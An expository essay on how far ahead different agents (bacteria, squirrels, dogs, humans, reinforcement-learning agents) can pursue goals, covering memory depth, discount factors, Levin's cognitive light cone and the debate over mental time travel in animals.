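# Time Horizons of Agents: How Far Ahead Microbes, Animals, Humans and Machines Can Pursue Goals

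## What a time horizon is and how it can be measured

The time horizon of an agent is how far from the present its memory, planning or goals reach. "Agent" here loosely means anything whose behaviour tends toward some states and away from others. A bacterium climbing a sugar gradient steers by what it sensed in the last few seconds. The nuts a squirrel buries in October will feed it in February. A person may plant an acorn to grow a tree that will reach full size long after her death.

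Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to measure how far ahead agents can pursue goals, but have mostly measured different things, so it helps to start with separate terms.

### Memory depth, planning depth and goal distance

*Memory depth* is how far in the past an event can be and still affect what a system does now through its internal state. *Planning depth* is how far ahead, in steps or time, the system looks when it compares possible actions. *Goal distance* is the time between now and the state of affairs that a goal concerns.

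All of these are tiny in a bacterium. *Escherichia coli* swims in runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random new direction. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* describes how the cell tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising and more often while it is falling, so runs toward higher concentrations last longer. To detect a rise, the cell must carry some trace of earlier concentrations. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that this trace covers about four seconds. The mechanism does not compare possible runs, so the planning depth is zero, and the goal, if "goal" is the right word, is a richer patch a few seconds away.

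Fox squirrels bury food in autumn and winter and dig it up through the spring (Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues, 2014, *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*), so their goal distance is months. Squirrels' memory depth is at least days. In a 1991 experiment, Lucia Jacobs and her team let eight hand-raised gray squirrels bury ten nuts each in one enclosure. Several days later, each squirrel dug up twice as many of its own nuts as of another's (Scientific American, *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?*). Yet their planning depth could be zero. Young squirrels that have never lived through a winter also store food (Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, *Instinct vs. Insight*), and they have no experience of winter from which to plan.

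The person planting the acorn may have a goal that is a century away. *The evolution of foresight* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 2007) notes that people can imagine events after their own deaths through mental time travel, the ability to recall particular past events and imagine particular future ones. Her planning depth depends on the unit, because her plan is very long in years but rather short in steps: pick a spot, dig, plant, and keep the deer off.

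Other combinations are easy to find. A climber who works out the next dozen holds is planning many steps toward a goal less than a minute away. A dog that flinches from a raised stick because somebody hit it years ago has a memory depth of years, but the blow it is avoiding would land within a second.

### What it means to pursue a distant goal

Burying food helps a squirrel survive next winter whether or not the squirrel has a mental representation of winter. So "the squirrel pursues a distant goal" could mean that its behavior serves a distant outcome, or that it represents that outcome. People who argue over whether the squirrel pursues a distant goal often agree on the facts about squirrels and disagree about what the statement means.

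On the functional reading, the statement means that the behaviour has a distant function, in that it exists because its later effects helped earlier squirrels to survive and breed. In *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel*, the individuals that recovered many cached seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season than those that recovered few. Such effects are enough for natural selection to favour hoarding, even if the squirrel does not foresee them. The English theologian William Paley had already recognised that the foresight in an instinct need not belong to the animal. In a passage reproduced in *The Emergence of Instinct*, he wrote that the prospection "is not in the animal, but in the Creator". Biologists have since explained such instincts by natural selection instead of God. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh coined *teleonomy*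 for this kind of end-directedness, hoping to keep the older word *teleology* for actions that an agent plans with alternative futures in mind.

Under the stricter, representational reading, the squirrel pursues a distant goal only if something inside it represents the distant state, such as hunger in February or bare trees.

The comparative reading is stricter still. It requires the squirrel to bury the nut because it has compared a future with buried nuts to a future without them. A system must represent futures to compare them, but it could represent one without comparing it to another. Many people can picture their retirement, for example, without having compared two ways of paying for it. The neuroscientist Sen Cheng denies that animals meet the comparative standard. In a statement from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2016), he says that there is no evidence that animals construct and compare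 future scenarios as humans do, and that a squirrel would keep hoarding even if people had fed it every winter since its birth.

Squirrels do adjust their effort to the value of the nut and the scarcity of food. Delgado and colleagues handed nuts one at a time to 23 wild fox squirrels and filmed them. The squirrels carried hazelnuts, which keep better, for about 34 seconds on average before eating or burying them, and peanuts for about 17. They spent about 42 seconds on each burial in summer, when food was scarce, and about 21 in autumn. But an inherited routine that responds to the nut and to current conditions would produce the same figures. The experiment therefore adds detail to the functional reading but provides no evidence for or against the other two.

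### Set points and representations

The simplest systems that anyone credits with goals are feedback systems. A *set point* is the state that such a system acts to restore. A thermostat set to 20 °C, for example, compares the room's temperature with that set point and runs the heating until the two match. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, in a 1943 paper that helped to found cybernetics, argued that all purposeful behaviour needs this kind of negative feedback, in which signals from the goal reach the system at some point and correct its course. The biologist Michael Levin (2019) builds on this idea in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, where he uses "goal" in the engineer's sense, to mean the state that a feedback system works toward and returns to after a disturbance.

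A set point has no date attached, so how long a system keeps a goal can be confused with how far ahead the goal lies. A thermostat that has run for thirty years has closed a gap of a degree or so many thousands of times, but each correction took minutes, so it does not have a thirty-year goal. Levin credits the cells of a body with a time horizon of decades, because together they maintain organs that outlast any one of them. Under a stricter definition, the decades would count as maintenance, and the horizon would be only the time a single repair takes.

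A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, that the system can use in the thing's absence, and that can be wrong. Someone who turns up on Tuesday for a job interview on Wednesday had a representation of the interview, but it had the wrong day. Suddendorf and Corballis describe such states as decoupled, meaning that they no longer depend on current sensory input. Levin classes one kind of slime mould memory as direct rather than representational. Slime moulds can learn to cross a bridge of salt to reach a reward, and he reports that they do this by storing the salt itself in their bodies.

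A thermostat's dial set to 20 °C corresponds to a temperature that the room may not have, but people can disagree about whether the dial represents that temperature. Levin suggests that working toward a set point may be the primitive origin of the ability to consider states other than the present one, which would make the difference between a cell and a planner one of degree. Someone who ties future goals to imagining particular events will say that the dial has nothing to do with the future. Measuring the thermostat more closely would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what something must do to count as a representation.

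### The discount factor and the effective horizon

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns from rewards, has the most exact account of how much the future counts. The agent acts in steps and tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its future rewards with later ones shrunk:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ the reward for the step after, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent short-sighted when γ is near 0. It also gives a mathematical reason for discounting, separate from impatience: when a task never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded.

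The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). *POMRL* (2022), like much of the field, uses this total as the *effective horizon*, the rough number of steps over which rewards still count. It is 10 steps when γ = 0.9, 100 when γ = 0.99, and 1,000 when γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its value, so it would have to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate reward to count as much.

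Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives a reward 100 steps away 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. For a fraction of 1 per cent and γ = 0.99, that is 459 steps. How long a horizon lasts in time depends on how often the agent acts. With γ = 0.99, an agent that acts ten times a second has an effective horizon of ten seconds, while one that acts once a day has an effective horizon of 100 days.

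Discounting determines how much a distant reward counts, but not how many steps ahead an agent plans. An agent can learn the expected return of each action in each situation by trial and error, then simply choose the available action with the highest value. That value may include rewards hundreds of steps away, though the agent simulates none of those steps when it chooses. Programs that search through sequences of actions have a planning depth in the strict sense, and there the task matters as much as the agent. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a task's effective planning window as the minimum number of steps an agent must look ahead to guarantee optimal choices. (The "effective horizon" in its title is a different quantity from 1/(1−γ).) If a task's window is three steps, perfect play doesn't show whether the player could look ahead thirty.

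### What an observer can measure

Memory depth is the easiest of these quantities to measure from outside. The observer changes something and sees how long the change affects behaviour. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, moved bacteria abruptly from one uniform concentration of an attractant to another. The new surroundings were the same in every direction, so the bacteria could respond only by comparing them with the past. They tumbled after a drop in concentration and swam more smoothly after a rise. Segall and colleagues later tethered single cells, exposed them to pulses, steps and ramps of stimulus, and worked out how much each moment of the past counted. The cells weighted the most recent second positively and the three seconds before it negatively. In mutants with a defective *cheZ* gene, the weighting reached back at least 40 seconds,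 so a change to one gene lengthened the cell's memory about tenfold.

Modellers write such a memory as a curve. For salt-loving microbes, *Haloarchaea swim slowly for optimal chemotactic efficiency in low nutrient environments* uses

R(t) = W k e^(−kt) [1 − kt/2 − (kt/2)²],

where t is the time since the cell met a given concentration, W is its sensitivity and k sets how fast the memory fades. Added up over the whole past, the positive and negative parts cancel exactly. A constant concentration, however high, thus has no effect, and the tumbling rate settles back to its baseline as if to a set point.

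An observer can test whether a system is pursuing a goal by disturbing it and watching whether it still reaches the goal. Levin reports that when experimenters displaced the facial organs of tadpoles, the eyes and jaws travelled along abnormal paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face. The greylag goose fails a similar test. She rolls a stray egg back to her nest with her bill, but if someone takes the egg away halfway through, Suddendorf and colleagues report, she finishes the movement without it. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence of a goal, and the observer also has to check whether behaviour changes when the goal is already met or has become unreachable.

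Planning depth is harder to measure, because it concerns what happens before the act. Researchers set tasks in which an early step becomes useful only later. *Why might animals remember?*, a 2024 review, reports that New Caledonian crows have completed three-step sequences, using one tool to get another, and great apes have completed sequences of up to five steps. Two dolphins at Disney World learned to drop a weight into a box and then poke a stick inside for a reward before a door shut about fifteen seconds later. When the experimenters put the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins could have solved the task by fetching it first, but they still dropped the weight first, came back too late, and gave up.

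That failure may not show how far ahead dolphins can plan, though Suddendorf and colleagues do conclude that dolphin foresight is quite restricted. The animals had already learned the order weight, then stick, and a strong habit can make an animal fail even if it is able to plan. Tests of patience have a worse problem. An animal that takes one grape now over three grapes ten steps later behaves, by the formula above, as though γ were below about 0.9. But suppose that in its habitat a delayed reward turns up only one time in four. Three grapes later are then worth three quarters of a grape on average, so taking the one is correct even with no discounting. *Why might animals remember?* reports the objection that many species rarely gain by waiting, so refusing to wait may not be evidence of whether an animal can think ahead.

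Even a clean choice may not show whether an agent's horizon is short or long. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². Suppose the left branch gives 5 immediately. An agent with γ below about 0.11 goes left because it discounts the 50 so heavily, and one with γ above about 0.89 goes left because it gives the later loss almost as much weight as the gain. Only agents in between go right. An observer who sees an agent go left needs a second fork to tell whether its horizon is very short or very long.

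A successful test can be just as ambiguous. Before crediting an animal with mental time travel, Suddendorf and Corballis want researchers to rule out chance, inherited predispositions, learned associations and general knowledge. They also count only problems the animal does not already face, so acting on present hunger is not evidence. The research organisation METR measures AI models differently, by the length of task they complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. This is a measure of work done and does not directly give memory depth, planning depth or goal distance.

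### Three views of what sets the horizon

In Levin's view, all goal-seeking systems lie on a single scale and differ in the size of their *cognitive light cone*, his term for the boundary in space and time of the largest goals a system can represent and pursue. A second view, which draws on Suddendorf and Corballis's work, is that only minds able to think about time have future goals, so the bacterium and probably the squirrel act in ways that have distant effects but have no future goals. A third view is that horizons depend on how well a system can predict its future from its past and on how much effort planning takes, so the best distance to look ahead changes with the agent's knowledge. In *POMRL*, for example, learners with more data do best with longer horizons.

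## The view that all goal-seeking systems lie on one scale

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues that evolution rules out a sharp line between real thinking and mere mechanism. Humans descend from single-celled organisms, so every human ability, including planning for next year, must have developed from simpler ones. No parent without "true cognition" ever had a child with it, and no embryo suddenly acquires preferences. Engineers could also build hybrids to fill any gaps that nature leaves. A person with an electronic implant might be 95 per cent human and 5 per cent machine, and a robot with some cultured brain cells might be the reverse. Levin knows of no convincing percentage at which cognition would begin.

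This is good evidence that any boundary will be blurred, but weaker evidence that there is no boundary, since day and night differ even though dusk falls between them. A gradual history also does not show that a single quantity grew throughout. Our ancestors acquired language gradually, but that does not place bacteria on a scale of grammatical ability. A common scale needs something that a bacterium, a dog and a person all have in different amounts. In a 2019 paper, Levin proposes the size of their goals.

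### The cognitive light cone

A goal here is a set point, like a thermostat's, so a system can have one without awareness, and Levin mostly leaves consciousness aside. He counts parts as one individual to the extent that they work toward the same set point. The individual's cognitive boundary is the most distant set of events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to regulate.

Levin draws this boundary on a diagram. Time runs up the vertical axis, with the present in the middle, memory below it and anticipation above. The horizontal axis stands for all three dimensions of space. He draws each individual as a shape around its current place and time. The shape is wide if the individual senses and acts far away, and tall if it remembers or anticipates a lot. The name "light cone" comes from relativity, where a light cone contains the events that a signal no faster than light could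 connect to a given point in space and time.

Levin's examples are a tick, a dog and a human. The tick's shape is tiny because it senses and acts only right beside itself and has little memory or ability to anticipate. The dog's shape reaches far into the past but not far into the future. Humans vary a great deal, but Levin gives them a memory of around 100 years and the ability to anticipate decades ahead, and some worry about the eventual death of the sun. Whatever lies outside an individual's shape is "mentally inaccessible" to it.

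This is a strong claim, because it means that even a well-trained dog with every reason to care about next month could not do so, since its brain cannot work with the idea. According to Levin, a fish can succeed at surviving because it looks only a short time ahead and usually lives that long. People can look past their own deaths, so they know they will eventually fail to survive, and he suggests this gives them a perhaps unique motive to put other goals first.

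The same living matter can contain several individuals. A swarm, its animals, their organs and their cells each have their own shape, and their goals can conflict. Levin sets no maximum size for these shapes and thinks the human one is unlikely to be the largest possible.

### How a horizon grows

A simple thermostat reacts only to the present. In Levin's account, the time horizon starts to grow when evolution adds components between the sensor and the response, so that the output depends on slightly earlier inputs. Extra feedback loops can then hold a state after its stimulus has gone. This gives the system a memory, which lets it respond to what usually comes next.

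Levin's early example is a bacterium that compares present and recent chemical concentrations as it swims. A heating system goes further if it has recorded how long the house takes to warm up and comes on at five so that the house is warm at seven. Animals that learn by association also go further, because a neutral sound that has often come before food or pain starts to matter to them.

But delay helps a system only if what it retains from the past carries some information about the future. A thermostat with a slow sensor, for example, gains nothing from its delay. It keeps heating after the room is warm enough, then lets it get too cold. Levin introduces this idea as a drive for information, or *infotaxis*, arguing that living things benefit from collecting information from as far away in space and time as they can, because it leaves them surprised less often.

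Cells extend their reach by connecting through gap junctions, channels that let charged atoms pass from one cell to the next. Many of an animal's cells are connected this way, so a cell deep in a tissue receives filtered signals about distant events. Levin argues that the cells' reach grows in time as well as in space, because the signals take time to spread and the network can hold a pattern. The connected cells also share information, which lets them work together toward a set point that none of them has alone, such as the length of a limb.

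He has experimental evidence for such large set points. When experimenters cut an early embryo in half, each half develops into a normal body. A tail grafted onto a salamander's flank slowly remodels itself into a limb. Developing kidney tubules normally have about ten cells around their circumference, but when researchers make the cells enormous, a single cell bends around on itself to form a tube of the same diameter. Cells can also reach an outcome as a group. When experimenters disturb the signals that distinguish an embryo's left from its right, the identity of each side becomes random, but all the cells on a side adopt the same one.

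In each of the first three cases, the tissue reaches a normal form from an abnormal start, which is a good reason to credit it with a goal larger than a cell. The cases are less informative about time. Levin cites an experiment in which a 24-hour exposure to a chemical cocktail set off limb growth that continued for 11 months. If something in the tissue specified the finished limb on the first day, the goal distance was 11 months. But if each stage of growth merely triggered the next, the horizon may have been no longer than one stage. A flatworm that regrows two heads after researchers alter its voltage pattern is a better candidate for having a stored specification.

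### Cancer as a shrinking horizon

If joining other cells enlarges a cell's horizon, isolation should shrink it, and Levin thinks this happens in cancer. In a healthy body, signals from other cells lead each cell to help maintain whole organs. A cell that loses its gap junctions no longer receives those signals. It behaves like its single-celled ancestors again, dividing as much as it can and moving to wherever conditions are best, and the rest of the body becomes an environment to exploit. Levin argues that the cell is no more selfish than before, but that the self it looks after has shrunk from the whole body to a single cell.

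He argues that the boundary also shrinks in time. Healthy cells maintain a body for up to about 100 years. Cancer cells may kill their host, and themselves with it, within a year, so he calls them "literally short-sighted".

Experiments support the part about communication. Researchers made pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles behave like a spreading cancer by changing the voltage of a particular group of cells. They also used voltage changes to stop human cancer genes from causing tumours. Plastic barriers between cells can also induce tumours, but the same plastic in powdered form does not, which suggests that the separation matters more than the material.

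There is much less evidence that the time horizon shrinks, because Levin's two durations measure different things. The 100 years is how long maintenance goes on, like a thermostat's years of service, while the single year is how soon a tumour may kill the patient. A slow tumour that grows for thirty years would have a thirty-year horizon if we measured it by maintenance. If we measured a single repair or cell division instead, healthy cells and cancer cells would both have horizons of days or weeks. The voltage experiments do not settle the matter, because a biologist who thinks that healthy tissue sends signals to stop growing, and that cancer cells no longer receive them, could expect the same results without mentioning horizons.

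### A number for the horizon

A formalism from 2025 replaces the shape on the diagram with a number. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, wrote partly in answer to critics who say that words like "learning" become metaphors when biologists apply them to cells. They borrow the idea of a *problem space* from research on human problem solving in the 1970s and extend it to

P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩.

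S is the set of states the system can be in, including its starting states and its goal states. O is the set of operators, the elementary moves that take the system from one state to another, each at some cost. C lists the moves that are physically impossible, and E scores each state as better or worse. H is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the system typically takes into account, so it is a planning depth. When the horizon is a length of time instead, the number of steps is

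H = ⌈τmax/Δt⌉,

where τmax is the furthest time ahead that the system takes into account, Δt is the length of a step, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Their first example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls toward higher concentrations of a chemical signal called cyclic AMP. Its states are positions on the cell membrane, which they divide into about 500 patches. Its moves are pseudopods, temporary bulges about 3 micrometres long that the cell pushes out roughly every 15 seconds. For the horizon, Chis-Ciure and Levin take the time that cyclic AMP needs to diffuse across the cell. The cell is L = 10 micrometres wide and the diffusion coefficient is D = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, so

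τ ≈ L²/D = (10⁻⁵)² / (3 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.33 seconds.

With a step of 0.3 seconds, the ratio is 1.1 and they put H at about 1. (Rounding up, as their definition requires, would give 2.)

Besides diffusion, another limit they mention is how long the cell's exploratory structures persist. If we use the 15 seconds between pseudopods as a rough estimate of that time and keep the 0.3-second step, H is 15/0.3 = 50. If we also count each move as one step, so that a step lasts 15 seconds, H goes back to 1.

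Their other example is the flatworm *Dugesia*, which can regrow its head. They take its horizon to be a phase of the worm's stem cell cycle that lasts about six hours. They also change the step to one second, which gives an H of about 22,000, and conclude that the flatworm's "predictive depth" is four orders of magnitude greater than the amoeba's.

| System | Time taken as the horizon | Length of a step | H, rounded up |
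|---|---|---|---|
| Amoeba | 0.33 seconds, for diffusion across the cell | 0.3 seconds | 2 |
| Amoeba | 15 seconds, between pseudopods | 0.3 seconds | 50 |
| Amoeba | 15 seconds, between pseudopods | 15 seconds, one pseudopod | 1 |
| Flatworm | 6 hours, for a phase of the cell cycle | 1 second | 21,600 |
| Flatworm | 6 hours, for a phase of the cell cycle | 0.3 seconds | 72,000 |
| Flatworm | 6 hours, for a phase of the cell cycle | 6 hours, one cell division | 1 |

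The values of H depend on how one counts steps, but part of the difference between the two organisms does not, because six hours is much longer than a third of a second whatever the step. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that, because the concept is new, estimates of it can rest only on "educated guesses".

The larger problem, which better data would not fix, is that a delay is different from foresight. The 0.33 seconds is how long a chemical takes to spread across a cell. It may limit how quickly the amoeba can compare its two ends, but it is not evidence that the amoeba takes account of anything 0.33 seconds ahead. Heat takes about a day to diffuse through a stone wall 30 centimetres thick, so the same formula with the same step would give the wall an H of about 300,000. Chis-Ciure and Levin could exclude the wall because it has no goal states, but they would still need a reason to think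 that a delay in a system with goals shows how far ahead the system looks.

Their main result does not depend on H. It is a measure of search efficiency,

K = log₁₀(τ_blind/τ_agent),

which compares the cost of reaching the goal by a random walk with the cost of reaching it in the agent's own way. They estimate that an amoeba wandering at random would need about 17,500 seconds to get to a food patch 100 micrometres away, while a real one following the gradient takes about 100. That makes K about 2.2, or an advantage of 150 to 200 times. The estimate is fairly robust, since halving the random walk's time lowers K by only 0.3. But no horizon appears anywhere in the calculation, so the result cannot confirm the value of H. If H really is about 1, it also means that an organism can do very much better than chance while looking almost no distance ahead.

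### What a common scale can compare

Levin (2019) wrote that the spectrum of agents is not a simple linear one, because natural and artificial agents vary in too many ways. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, go further and describe the light cone as multidimensional. Its dimensions include reach in space, depth of memory and anticipation, the size and complexity of goals, the variety of means for achieving them, the complexity of the problems the agent faces, and the range of others it cares for. They "do not necessarily co-vary". Their example is the honey bee, which may pursue navigational goals across a relatively large area but have limited depth in time.

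If the dimensions can vary independently, many pairs of agents can't be ranked overall. A human's light cone is larger than a tick's because it is larger in every dimension. But if a bee's goals were further away in space than a squirrel's and closer in time, neither animal would have the larger cone unless somebody decided how many metres equal an hour. In physics the speed of light provides that conversion, which is why a real light cone has a definite slope. Levin suggests that the speed at which information crosses an agent's body might play a similar role, but he leaves the comparison with relativity for later work.

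So "one scale" can at most mean that the same questions apply to every goal-seeking system. That is still informative, because it would let a biologist compare how far back a tissue's memory and a dog's memory go, which someone who reserves memory for brains would refuse to do. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, is similarly modest. It maps cells, slime moulds, organs and engineered tissues by spatial, computational and developmental complexity, but positions them only relative to one another and says that "the space is not metric". Readers can see which of two systems is rated more complex in some respect, but not by how much.

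The light cone's time axis has figures in seconds and years, but they vary widely. Pezzulo and Levin give single cells "minutes of memory and anticipation" in a caption, and say elsewhere that cells influence their environment at the scale of milliseconds. These may be compatible, since a cell could anticipate further ahead than it can act. Still, a minute is 60,000 milliseconds, and they give no measurement for either figure.

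### The dog's two weeks

Levin's limits for dogs are similarly loose. In a caption in his 2019 paper, he writes that nobody can get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. In the main text, he writes that "next month" and the adjacent town are probably beyond a dog. He cites no experiment for either claim.

The two statements are consistent, because a dog that cannot care about something two weeks away cannot care about next month either. But both give only upper limits, which would also be true if a dog's horizon were ten days or ten minutes, so they do not determine where the boundary belongs on the diagram.

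Levin also seems to hold the dog to a stricter standard than cells, whose decades of maintenance count toward their horizon. A dog that chases strangers out of the same garden every day for ten years keeps restoring one set point, a garden without strangers, so by the standard for cells its horizon should be ten years. But Levin limits the dog's horizon to less than two weeks because it cannot "operate with notions about" later events. By that standard, cells would have hardly any horizon unless something in them represents next month.

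He could answer that a dog's body and the dog as a behaving animal are different individuals with different boundaries, since his theory allows one individual to contain another. That would explain how one dog can have two horizons, but not why maintenance should count toward only one of them.

### Turning the diagram into a measurement

Levin says that researchers should fill in the diagrams with behavioural data from organisms, AI agents, single cancer cells and tumours. To do so, they would need to use the same method of identifying goals, and the same rule for where the boundary lies, for every system.

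To decide whether a system has goals, Levin proposes using whichever model of it gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. Thermodynamics predicts everything a thermos flask does, so there is no need to say that the flask "knows" whether to keep soup hot or lemonade cold. Newton's laws are not enough to predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go, so a model that includes goals is useful. Whether a system has goals is therefore an empirical question, though Levin accepts that the answer depends partly on the observer.

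The rule for the boundary is still missing. *Cognition spaces* comes close to one in its formula for agency. Solé and colleagues start with a viability function V, which measures how far a system is from death or collapse, and add up its expected value over a period T:

J(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ V dt].

Here π is the system's policy, meaning how it chooses its actions. Agency is how strongly J changes when π changes, or roughly how much the system's own choices matter to its survival. But whoever does the calculation has to choose the horizon T, so the formula can't be used to find a system's horizon.

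A more direct rule would be to change only an outcome that arrives after some delay, give the agent a chance to learn about the change, and see whether it behaves differently. The experimenter would then lengthen the delay until the behaviour stopped adjusting. This could give a number for a dog's time horizon. A squirrel's might be surprisingly low, if Cheng is right that winter feeding would not stop it from hoarding. The rule would apply the same test to dogs and tissues, though it would not distinguish an agent that represents the distant outcome from one that has learned a habit by trial and error.

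Researchers have measured a version of the light cone in one simulation, mostly its extent in space. Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, modelled an embryo as a scrambled 30-by-30 grid of black and white cells that had to rearrange itself into a smiling face. Cells in the wrong place were "stressed" and moved by swapping places with others. Cells already in the right place stayed put and blocked the way. But in some embryos, a blocked cell could pass its stress on to the neighbours in front of it, which would then open a temporary passage.

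With stress sharing, embryos formed the complete face after about 400 generations of simulated mutation and selection. Without it, the best embryos scored only 0.91 out of 1 after 1,000 generations. This was lower than the 0.975 scored by embryos whose cells could not move and that improved by mutation alone.

Shreesha and Levin then measured how far away a moving cell could dislodge another in one embryo whose cells shared stress and one whose cells did not. At the first step, the distance was 30 grid units with sharing and 5 without. It fell to zero at step 85 with sharing and at step 10 without. They conclude that sharing stress enlarges the cognitive light cone.

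The measurement is clear, but it measures how far cells affect one another rather than the size of their goals. Both embryos had the same target, the whole face, and in both of them a cell's own stress depended only on whether that cell was in the right place. The embryos differed in whether cells could get past each other. The time figures have a similar problem, since the embryo without sharing stopped at step 10 because its cells were stuck. The distance of 30 units is also the full width of the grid, so it may partly reflect the size of the simulation. With only one embryo of each kind, we cannot tell how much the distances vary between runs.

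The same simulation also suggests that a system's goals can be hard to infer from its internal signals. Shreesha and Levin mapped which cells were stressed as an embryo developed, to test whether an observer could work out the target from the map. For an embryo building a thumbs-up sign, the map's similarity to the target rose from about 0.53 to just over 0.6. For one building the smiling face, it fell from just under 0.5 to about 0.25, while random maps stayed near 0.5. The maps showed that the embryo was developing towards a target, but did not reveal which one. Shreesha and Levin knew the target because they had programmed it in, which nobody can do for a dog or a tumour.

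## The view that only minds able to think about time have future goals

Levin credits a system with a goal when a model that includes goals predicts its behaviour best. Several psychologists and philosophers hold that an agent can have a future goal only if it can also think about a time other than the present, and that humans are probably the only animals that can.

### Tulving and the spoon test

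The psychologist Endel Tulving did much to shape this view. He distinguished *semantic memory*, which holds general knowledge, from *episodic memory*, which holds events a person has lived through. Someone uses semantic memory to know that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand, and episodic memory to recall the lesson in which she learned it. In 1983 Tulving wrote that other animals can learn, adapt and solve problems, but "cannot travel back into the past in their own minds".

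Tulving originally defined episodic memory by what it stores: what happened, where and when. But Suddendorf and Corballis point out that people know these things about their own births without remembering being born. Tulving later emphasized the experience of remembering, which he called *autonoetic* (self-knowing) consciousness. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving propose that it depends on the frontal lobes and makes healthy adults aware of their own experiences in the past, present and future. In 2005 Tulving still denied that any other species, including gorillas and chimpanzees, had it in "quite the same full-fledged form".

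Nobody can observe an animal's experience directly, so Tulving proposed a test of behaviour. He took it from an Estonian children's story about a girl who dreams of a party with chocolate pudding, which she cannot eat because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal would pass the *spoon test* if it used a past experience to prepare in one place for a need that would arise later in another. The test does not require language, and *Reflections on the Spoon Test* (Wilkins and Clayton, 2019) uses it to discuss whether pre-verbal children and non-verbal animals might plan in "wordless thoughts".

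The test is good at ruling out responses to whatever is in front of the animal, because there is no pudding in the bedroom. It is less good at detecting autonoetic consciousness, because a traveller who works through a packing list would pass without picturing the trip.

### Foresight as a set of components

Suddendorf and Corballis coined "mental time travel" in 1997 for the ability to relive past events and "pre-live" future ones. In their 2007 paper, they argue that imagining the future is the more important part. Remembering the past can give an animal an evolutionary advantage only if it changes what the animal does next, so they think episodic memory mainly supplies raw material for imagining what might happen. This would explain why episodic memory is so unreliable, why people's memories and expectations both lose detail with distance from the present, and why children become able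 to say what they did yesterday and what they will do tomorrow at about the same age, around four.

They distinguish three ways of preparing for the future. *Procedural* prospection is a learned response to a present signal, as when an animal salivates at a sound that usually precedes food. *Semantic* prospection uses general knowledge and doesn't need a signal, as when someone knows that the sun will set this evening. *Episodic* prospection, or mental time travel into the future, is imagining a particular event, such as the light fading over a particular beach.

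Suddendorf and Corballis compare this last ability to putting on a play because both require many skills at once. In 2007, they assessed the evidence for each skill in other animals.

| Part of the theatre | What it contributes | Evidence in other animals in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Imagining a situation while keeping track of the real one | Some, mainly in great apes |
| Playwright | Recombining stored knowledge into new events | Stored knowledge in some species, but little sign of open-ended recombination |
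| Actors | Predicting other individuals and one's own future self | Great apes recognise themselves in mirrors, but no good evidence that they understand false beliefs |
| Set | Knowing how objects behave and how events are spread over time | Apes can track hidden objects; many species have internal clocks, but none has shown explicit concepts of time |
| Director | Comparing possible futures and judging how likely and desirable they are | Very limited |
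| Executive producer | Resisting impulses, managing several goals and acting at the right moment | Nothing comparable to humans |
| Broadcaster | Telling others about past and future events | None |

The last of these helps people coordinate their plans, but Suddendorf and Corballis do not think foresight requires language. A serious weakness in any of the others would limit foresight as a whole. For example, an ape might be able to imagine a situation that is not in front of it but be unable to imagine wanting something different from what it wants now, so its foresight would serve only its present wants.

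This account can be defended against Levin's argument that evolution leaves no room for a sharp break, because gradual improvements in the skills behind foresight could look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Suppose, for illustration, that foresight needs six independent skills, all of which must work. If each works half the time, all six work together less than 2 per cent of the time. If each works 90 per cent of the time, all six work together 53 per cent of the time.

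Suddendorf and Corballis add that the intermediate cases may be extinct. The human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage five or six million years ago, and all the other species on the human side have died out, perhaps partly because our ancestors outcompeted them. There was also enough time for a break to evolve. They cite J. B. S. Haldane's calculation that a variant with a fitness advantage of 1 per cent can spread from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of a population in just over 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years at 25 years per generation. None of this is evidence that the break exists, and they offer their evolutionary stories only to show that one could have evolved.

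### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

Suddendorf and Corballis take their most specific claim about animals from 1985 work by Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler. This claim, the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, is that non-human animals cannot act for a future need they do not feel now. On this view, a hungry chimpanzee might work toward food it will eat later, but one that has just drunk its fill could not set water aside for tomorrow's thirst.

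The hypothesis limits which needs an animal can take into account, not how many hours or days ahead its goals can be. An animal that always wanted grapes could in principle prepare for grapes a week away. But Suddendorf and Corballis think an animal that cared only about its current needs would have little reason to think about the remote future.

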